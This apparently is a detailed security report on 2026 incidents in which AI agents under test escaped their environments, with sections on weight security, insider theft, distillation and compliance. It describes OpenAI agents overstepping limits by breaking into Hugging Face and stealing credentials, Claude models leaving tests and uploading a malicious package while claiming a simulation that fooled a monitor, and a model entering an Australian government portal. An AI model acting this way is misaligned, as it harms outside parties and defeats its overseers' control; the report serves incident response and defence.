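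Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly three days after containing it, before it knew whose agents were responsible. In its notice, the company admitted that it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data, and advised all users to replace their access tokens. The answer came on 27 July. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test they were taking.

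Hugging Face published early, so its account contained some mistakes. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets. On 30 July it also corrected what it had written about third parties, making clear that the maintainers of the test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. Dubach thinks the first notice was appropriately cautious given what the company knew at the time. The insurer could also publish early and correct mistakes later, but it should be slower to name outsiders than to describe its own losses.

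As noze points out, no outside investigator has publicly confirmed Hugging Face's account. The best corroboration is that OpenAI, in its own investigation, found stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. The two accounts aren't fully independent, though, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report.

### A model that will read an attack

Hugging Face's analysts had about 17,600 recorded actions to go through. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person nearly 37 working days. The company instead had AI agents analyse the log, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials that the attackers had touched. It estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days.

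Hugging Face's team first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the real attack commands. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf told an audience at Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki, that the company had tried several models before giving up on closed ones.

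Anthropic's later tests help explain the refusals. It ran three of its safety filters over records of its own models' break-ins, and each filter flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps in every record. One flagged step is enough to end a session. The tests didn't use Hugging Face's logs, but a responder who submits thousands of similar commands will almost certainly set off the same filters, because the text looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it.

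Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. It ran the model on its own servers, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords left the company. The logs contained the attackers' traffic in encoded form. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team found after decoding the traffic. Replacing only the credentials found by the simple search would have left the other three-quarters usable.

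Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Defenders can avoid the problem in at least two other ways. OpenAI runs a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities, and it added Hugging Face after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). A company would need to apply before it has an emergency. A small company can also rely on a forensic firm that has a suitable model.

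A model's country of origin has become a point of dispute. SMARTmania's Czech article *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a summit in Dublin that companies should stick to Western models for cybersecurity, and contrasts her advice with Hugging Face's experience. Running a model on isolated servers prevents its developer from seeing the data, but the model could still contain a hidden backdoor, so analysts should check its main conclusions against the raw logs.

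The evidence for having such a model ready comes from one company, Hugging Face, which is unusually well placed because its business is hosting AI models. It also hasn't published how often the model misread the log. The insurer can easily check whether the model its security team normally uses would refuse to analyse an attack log. An analyst could give it the testers' log after each of the insurer's twice-yearly outside tests. If the model refuses, the insurer should ask its forensic firm which model the firm would use instead, and whether that model has handled a real attack log.

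### OpenAI as the source

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They could fetch software only through an internal package server called Artifactory, which they used to post messages to one another.

The company had several chances to notice the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its August report describes them in enough detail for readers to compare what staff knew with what they did.

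| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not bring its significance to the leaders responsible for incidents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
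| 5 July | After the package server crashed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on it | Took the server offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported odd use of accounts linked to the package server | Began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

OpenAI's response of 5 July was competent by ordinary security standards. It preserved the evidence, rebuilt the server and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the software's maker, the next day. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July the agents reached the internet again. Staff had treated a control incident as a break-in through a faulty server. They fixed the software but restarted the same kind of agents on the same kind of task, even though some of the models had experience with a message board from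 their training.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim than the company does. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI might have restarted it a week later, as it did in July. But somebody would have had to decide that the restart was safe.

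The alert on 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Between the alert at 12:03 UTC and the first shutdowns at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account. The secrets included sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

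OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face by luck. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it got in touch again to help cancel some stolen Hugging Face credentials that its responders had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Investigators then compared their evidence and found OpenAI's server name in Hugging Face's records. If the two security teams had exchanged technical details on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

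Tom's Hardware describes a delay of roughly ten days between the break-in and OpenAI's confirmation to the victim, Hugging Face. For nearly all of that time, OpenAI hadn't detected that it was responsible. It notified Hugging Face promptly, on the day it found the evidence, and told the public the next day.

OpenAI took longer to switch off the model than to tell people about it. It blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down another copy from the same family, which they had found running with little traffic. An inventory of every running copy would have shortened this search.

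### What OpenAI published, and what it changed

By late July, Hugging Face, the victim, had published more about the hack than OpenAI, the company responsible. Forlini (2026) draws this contrast in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

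Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the warnings of May and June, the response on 5 July and everything from 19 July onwards. The outside review therefore can't settle how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers.

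OpenAI promised changes that match its failures fairly closely. It is writing rules for which agent behaviour staff must escalate, and how urgently. It will name the teams that must take part and state who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. It is building a way to find and halt tests across the company, and to end a test automatically if the person on call doesn't answer.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length, but staff tested the monitor on a past event they already understood.

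On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run allegedly escaped its closed environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection had improved greatly since the spring, but stopping an agent still had to wait for a person to act.

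OpenAI also slowed its own work. It held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and later paused training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI will resume them once stricter safeguards are ready. Pauses like these set a developer back, so they are better evidence of a changed attitude than a list of planned measures, though they don't show that the new safeguards work.

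California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK stresses that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta also claims that the company missed or ignored signs before July. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations. If both numbers are right, the public record covers about a third of the cases OpenAI counted, and the company's responses to the rest could have been better or worse.

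### Anthropic's search of its old tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to review records of past cybersecurity tests. The review covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, which Anthropic made public on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set of tests that the company's first search had overlooked. The tests included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic explains that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the records.

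The second search was more systematic. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records, about 2 per cent, that the scan picked out. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. An organisation that needs to check old logs should probably also apply a simple rule to everything first, then have a model review the results.

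There was no containment time to measure. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and Anthropic's account does not mention anyone intervening. In one case the model stopped its own attack after realising that the systems were real, but when Anthropic replayed the situation, the model usually carried on. In the January case the model tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. A test environment should give an agent a way to stop and report a problem, which takes very little work to build.

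Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties. Its account doesn't give the dates.

Anthropic also had to retract its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a partner had left the test environment connected to the internet and the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that its models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. This is the best argument from 2026 for recording the cause of an incident as "unknown" until somebody investigates it.

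### The changes of 31 August, and a reorganisation that came first

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company did in the month after its disclosure:

- It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own.
- It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.
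- It built a filter that detects an attempt to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.
- It moved high-risk internal tests into more strongly isolated systems.
- It asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to make sure that the task has a solution, to state the boundaries as instructions and to monitor runs as they happen.

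The filter ends the task without waiting for a person, which deals with the weakness that the California complaint alleges at OpenAI. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it tested them on cases it already knew about.

Another of its monitors, which reviews records after the event, did badly in the same tests. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the worst incident, in which a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

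The same post describes a much larger shift of staff, in which Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also moved temporarily into safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

This reorganisation began in early April, so it was not a response to the July incidents. The security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Among other things, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

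The effort had clear goals and the authority to interrupt other work, but Anthropic admits that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most tests, the company reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Moving 150 engineers could not protect environments outside the programme. The insurer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if its AI inventory left out the test copies of the claims assistant used by contractors.

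### Casar's criticism

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar (2026) wrote again on 2 September to complain that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. He wanted to know how often its models had left their permitted environments in the past year, and what rules it had for telling its leaders, the affected parties and the government.

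His sharpest point is that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The chronology supports him, because the review began only after a competitor's disclosure, and Anthropic later confirmed that it generally checked a sample of test records. He also asked whether Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone had the job of reading the network logs.

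Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There turned out to be a fourth, which shows why a company should avoid giving such an assurance after a single search. Anthropic has since published the record of the worst incident and the results of the experiments Casar had asked about. Its published accounts still leave out the internal rules for escalating and reporting incidents, the part other organisations could learn most from.

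Anthropic gave its outside reviewer, METR, more freedom than OpenAI gave its reviewer. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Staff may also share confidential information with METR. This access would let METR examine why nobody noticed the test runs, which a review of the attacks alone would not explain.

### The Australian Medicare portal

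On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. The model was in training, and its task was to find out how much public money the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it got into a non-public part of the service, ran commands and downloaded internal files and login details, according to SMARTmania. OpenAI says the model did not reach patients' records.

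OpenAI told the Australian government about the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. On 28 September it published an apology and admitted that it should have shared its first findings with the authorities sooner. On 4 October it added the National Parks and Wildlife Service of New South Wales to its list of affected Australian bodies, bringing the total to five. OpenAI is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend, by the end of the year, better ways to report incidents and protect government systems.

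The public record doesn't show when OpenAI discovered the access, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 84 days passed before the discovery and how much after. The apology implies that OpenAI knew about the access for some of that time without disclosing it. On 28 July, nearly six weeks after the access to the portal, OpenAI promised to continue notifying the owners of affected services directly and said it knew of nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

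If a notice comes late, the recipient may already have deleted the evidence. An agency that kept its logs for 90 days would have had six days after 10 September to save those from 18 June, and one that kept them for 30 days would have lost them in July. The victim would then have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the model did. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the press it had notified affected organisations, but a notice is much more useful while the recipient can still check it against its own logs.

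### The four responses compared

The times below start with the first unauthorised access to an outsider's system, except where the table states otherwise.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to contain | Time to notify | Had ready | Lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Probably less than a day | 58 hours | Public notice after 5 days | AI triage, full logs, staff able to run their own model | Weekend alerting that reached someone fast, and a tested model for forensics |
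| OpenAI, for the same attack | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | First runs stopped 5.5 hours after the alert; last known copy of the model family off 10 days after it | Hugging Face on the day of the link, the public a day later | Monitoring of its own network, outside advisers | A rule for stopping a run, and a route from researchers to incident leaders |
| Anthropic, January to July | About 3 months for the April incident, 7 for the January one | No known intervention; runs lasted 10 to 34 hours | Public notice of three incidents 7 days after the review began; dates of private notices unknown | Stored records of old tests | Live monitoring of partners' tests |
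| Medicare portal, June | Unknown, at most 84 days | Unknown | 84 days to the government, 102 to the public apology | Records that allowed a later search | A deadline for telling victims |

Hugging Face responded best on these figures by a wide margin. It took 58 hours, compared with the 247-day average in IBM's breach study. The comparison somewhat favours Hugging Face, because IBM's average includes quiet intrusions, which are harder to notice than a swarm of agents making thousands of requests a day. Wolf said that the many simultaneous attempts revealed the agents. Even so, the agents took 18 hours to gain control of several clusters, so a response on the Saturday afternoon would have prevented much of the harm.

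The three cases on the operators' side share a different weakness. No alarm at OpenAI or Anthropic alerted staff at the time that an agent was harming somebody else. Ordinary monitoring protects a company's own systems, and OpenAI's did eventually raise an alarm about those. An operator can partly close this gap by treating any unexpected outgoing connection from an agent as an incident. The insurer's assistant needs to contact only the model supplier, the mail server and two internal systems, so the insurer would need only a short list of permitted addresses and one alarm.

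Staff also found it hard to stop an agent after noticing a problem. On 27 June OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using a server in an unintended way, but the person on call to advise on stopping the run judged this unnecessary. Giving people the authority to stop an agent, as the SANS author and the insurer's plan recommend, would not have changed the outcome, because the responders decided not to use it.

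The insurer's plan should therefore stop the assistant by default whenever it goes outside its permitted actions, as well as allowing an analyst to stop it. Even one false alarm a month would cost less than 17,000 euros a year in manual work. OpenAI's costs are far higher because a stopped test can delay much more valuable research, and that pressure probably explains part of the decision in June.

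A victim needs to know whom to call. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection only because one of them happened to ask about stolen passwords. The insurer could publish a security contact address on its website and name someone to read it at weekends. If someone else's agent attacks the insurer, the insurer's logs will probably contain the name of a server that the agent's owner would recognise.

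## What more does a company that trains frontier models need?

A frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable of their time, needs everything the insurer needs. It must also protect its models' weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The likely thieves include foreign intelligence services and the developer's own staff.

A report on protecting weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates that training cost 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, so a thief avoids nearly all of the total cost. The report also cites leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, at least one of which was among the most capable of its time.

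Designs and training data need protection too, but RAND considers weights easier to guard. Few people need to read the whole weight file, and several terabytes are hard to move unnoticed.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gave companies and governments a common vocabulary for how well a developer protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier developers and six government security specialists, and looked for real cases of each method of attack. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 attack routes in the result. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, is the company that was involved in Anthropic's faulty tests. RAND sorts the routes into nine groups, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain* also describes:

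- running unauthorised code, for example through a known flaw that nobody has patched
- using existing credentials, such as a stolen password
- undermining the system that controls access
- getting round the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as copying a model by questioning it
- hard-won access to data or networks, such as a wiretap
- breaking into a building
- tampering with hardware or software from a supplier
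- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

The five security levels describe defences by the attacker they should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, 1,000 dollars |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, 10,000 dollars |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, 1 million dollars |
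| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, 10 million dollars and a state's resources |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, 1 billion dollars |

The levels rest on expert judgement: RAND's scores for which attackers can use which route are rounded averages of opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The difference between levels 2 and 4 is still meaningful, but the difference between level 3 and just below it means much less. A company could also do everything on the list for a level and still have its weights stolen by a route that isn't on the list. SecurityWeek highlights the doubt expressed in the report about whether current methods can secure future models that have to interact with the internet, as nearly all commercial models do.

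Two later frameworks use these levels. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability a model might reach. Models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks get level 2, and models that could fully automate AI research get level 4. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels from weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. It lists 44 attack routes and recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow the practices at the lower levels of this framework.

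Companies are vaguer about the level they have reached. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it gives no RAND level. The phrase probably comes closest to level 3, since "most attackers" leaves out the strongest states. Anthropic adds that it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

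### What a Google engineer took

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer involved confidential files, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded the files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He first copied their contents into the notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

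The indictment covered more than 500 files. The evidence at trial included more than 2,000 pages on Google's custom chips, its networking and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Google took reasonable care by ordinary standards. It restricted these files to staff whose work involved them, logged file transfers, compared logins with door records and trained everyone to protect its secrets. But Ding's job gave him legitimate access to much of the material. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that on some days when he was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at the office.

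Google caught Ding through a later upload, on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him within six days, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but he did not mention the earlier files. According to trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have done this after signing the statement. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the first uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier.

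A company that catches an employee making one unauthorised upload should search that person's whole transfer history the same day. Google already had the records of Ding's transfers in its logs, and such a search would have revealed the theft three weeks earlier, though by then most of the files had been outside the company for over a year.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The seven trade-secret theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

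His sentence was 12 months minus one day in prison and more than 189,000 dollars in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Business Today also reports a fine of 25,000 dollars, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives 2,500. The sentence came more than four years after the first upload. Prosecution may deter some employees, but it does little to protect the secrets.

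### Guarding against insiders and escaped agents

An **insider-risk programme** has one small group combine signals that different departments usually hold. In Ding's case, these were a second job, a five-month stay in China that began in October 2022, a colleague using his badge, odd transfers and a resignation. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the programme will mostly investigate honest people. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, two of whom are stealing files, and its monitoring flags both thieves and 2 per cent of everyone else. The group would have to check 62 people, 60 of them innocent. At two hours each, this would take one investigator about three weeks.

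The larger drawback of monitoring staff is that it erodes trust. Staff may stop travelling or talking to colleagues at other laboratories, and suspicion can easily fall on people with family abroad. The company should therefore base its alerts on what people do with files and accounts, never on their nationality. It should also tell staff what it monitors.

**Multi-person approval** prevents anyone from reading the weights on their own, so a bribed engineer, or a hacker with an engineer's password, needs a second person to agree. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes two-party controls on its models, with access checked user by user.

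The time lost to approvals depends on how often researchers need the file itself. If a hypothetical laboratory had 40 requests a day and each took half an hour to approve, its researchers would lose 20 hours a day waiting. RAND points out that most uses of weights don't require free access to the whole file, so researchers can use software that runs the model without letting them copy it. If that covered nine requests in ten, the delay would fall to two hours a day. The second person is the weak point. A colleague scanned Ding's badge as a favour, and an approver who grants friends' requests the same way adds no protection.

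**Separation of duties** stops one person from both committing a theft and hiding it. The engineers who maintain the weight store should not be able to edit its logs, and people who write code that handles the weights should not approve that code for release. Separating duties adds handovers, and a small research group may not have enough people to divide the work. The same rule should apply to AI agents, since Anthropic's roadmap lists AI models among possible insiders.

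**Limits on outgoing data** slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. With a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, the copy takes 40 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would still leave a thief needing ten days. The limit also gets in the way of researchers who have a legitimate reason to send out a large dataset, so someone has to be available to grant exceptions.

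The limit works badly on servers that answer customers, because those have to send out a great deal of text. It also wouldn't have stopped Ding, whose 2,000 pages would come to only a few megabytes as plain text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that know-how can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. They propose limiting how much any one person knows, but the burden rises steeply. At their two highest levels, a developer may need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might require a government's help and years of preparation. Researchers who can't discuss their work across teams will also repeat each other's mistakes.

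**A named security owner for each training and test environment** would have helped in the 2026 incidents, in which agents escaped from tests that no one was watching closely enough. The owner checks the environment before use, watches the run and can stop it without the research team's consent. This protects the model weights as well as outsiders, because an agent that escapes into the developer's internal network may be able to reach the weight store. Researchers lose some time to the check before each new type of run. If the owner also checks every repeat of an approved run, researchers will lose time needlessly and the owner will soon face pressure to stop checking.

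**Oversight of outside evaluators** covers the organisations that test a model before release. Anthropic lets them query the model over the internet through its ordinary interface, without giving them the weights. For eligible tests, it also uses settings that store none of the content. This protects the test questions, but it can leave the evaluator with the only full record of what the model did, so the developer couldn't tell from its own logs if an agent attacked an outsider. The contract should specify who keeps the records, for how long, and who watches the test while it runs, although this gives evaluators less privacy and slows them down somewhat.

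### Copying a model through its own service

None of these measures stops model extraction, because the attacker only needs a customer account. RAND lists mimicry as a way to steal a model, but its recommendations do not cover misuse of a developer's public service. A company could therefore reach level 5 and still have many of its model's capabilities copied.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of putting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation, the training method behind model extraction, is legitimate when the developer allows it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns.

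| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times February's figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying saved conversations from resellers, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company that sold access to American models in order to collect the exchanges.

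Anthropic says Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A busy programmer with a coding agent could plausibly produce that many, so a limit on each account would also catch honest customers. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

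Anthropic therefore looks for what accounts have in common. In February it linked accounts by their network addresses, payment methods, timing and request details, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. This work is more like fraud investigation than network security, so a developer needs staff who know how criminals create false identities and use stolen cards.

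The defences affect honest customers as well. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, new accounts can't alter earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning, and some users have to prove their identity. There is some evidence that defences work, at least for the models that have them. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker, so a developer has to protect its older models too.

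All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling chips to China. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The most useful support comes from OpenAI, which, according to Just Security, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect output. OpenAI has a similar commercial interest, but it can check its own logs. How much the copied answers improved the Chinese models is still unknown.

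### What the companies have promised

The three best-known developers have made different kinds of security promises. Anthropic sets goals with target dates, OpenAI made work on one model conditional on stronger controls, and Google DeepMind ties its level of security to what its models can do.

| Company | Commitment | Status | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 | Under way; data-centre and platform security added in October 2026 | Whether the date or wording changes |
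| Anthropic | Prototype an extremely secure research environment by 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", by its own account | Whether it later puts the design into use, if it says so |
| Anthropic | Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and have AI search them for threats, by 1 January 2027 | Not reported as complete in October 2026 | Little beyond Anthropic's own report |
| OpenAI | Strengthen controls before internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, could continue | Paused work that fell short in August; restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August | The announced pauses, but not whether the controls work |
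| Google DeepMind | Recommended RAND levels that rise with a model's abilities | A standing framework without completion dates | The thresholds, but not the security behind them |

Anthropic's roadmap is the easiest to follow because the company archives earlier versions. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the secure prototype from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated ones "in the near future", but it had not focused on the physical security that such a site would need. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic to detect tampering with a model's output. The signing had caught one harmless fault.

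Publishing a goal puts some pressure on a company to meet it, but the goal is weak evidence of security if the company can rewrite it and mark it as achieved. OpenAI's condition is stricter in one respect, because research stops until the controls are judged good enough, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself and delays hurt its own business. Google DeepMind's approach has the clearest link to a published standard, but it depends on the company's own judgement of when a model has crossed a threshold.

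Outsiders can read these documents and compare versions, and Anthropic's customers can see certificates from independent assessors. The insurer should ask its supplier for such certificates before renewing its contract. But Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and only its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps govern it see the whole text. Outsiders can't learn from any of the three companies' commitments how many people can read the weights today, or how often someone refuses a request. A theft might also go unnoticed, because the thief leaves the original file in place.

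Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with deeper access than usual, could check some of this. Anthropic has committed to having them and set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support them. One useful test would be to put a dummy weight file in the store, have a red team try to copy it out, and publish how long the company took to notice. Attackers would learn little about the defences from the result, although a company that was slow to notice might not want to publish it.

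## How does an organisation keep track of its legal duties and its own controls?

Frontier developers can change their own security promises but not their legal duties. Both they and companies like the insurer must by law report incidents, protect data and inform customers, and several laws often require much the same thing. An organisation can keep track of its duties and controls in a compliance register, a table that links each duty to the security control that fulfils it, the control's owner, the evidence that the control exists and the date of its last test.

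*Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, recommends identifying the company's role, the provision that covers the system, the resulting obligation, and the date it starts to apply for each AI system before filling in such a table.

### Five rows of the insurer's register

| Duty | Control | Owner | Evidence | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data secure (GDPR); protect systems and data (DORA) | The software opens only the policy registered to the sender's address | Lead developer for claims | Log of refused lookups | 1 December: 50 requests for other people's policies, all refused |
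| Detect incidents (DORA); document data breaches (GDPR) | A log store that no agent can alter, with entries going back 13 months | Analyst in the security operations centre | Settings of the store | 16 November: analyst found an email from a year earlier and could not delete it |
| Report incidents on time (DORA, GDPR) | A form that records when staff became aware, and a rota of people who may file a report | Data protection officer | Completed forms | 12 October: drill, first notice ready in three hours |
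| Tell customers that they are dealing with AI (AI Act) | The mail server adds a line to each of the assistant's replies | Head of claims | Sent emails | 2 December: line present in 200 replies out of 200 |
| Agree help during incidents with technology suppliers (DORA) | A contract term and an emergency number | AI security lead | Signed contract | 21 November, a Saturday: failed, because nobody answered |

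The insurer already uses its log store to meet duties under two laws. If it later bought a high-risk AI system, it could also use the store to meet the AI Act's requirement that deployers keep such a system's logs for at least six months. If someone proposes keeping logs for less time, the register shows which duties depend on them.

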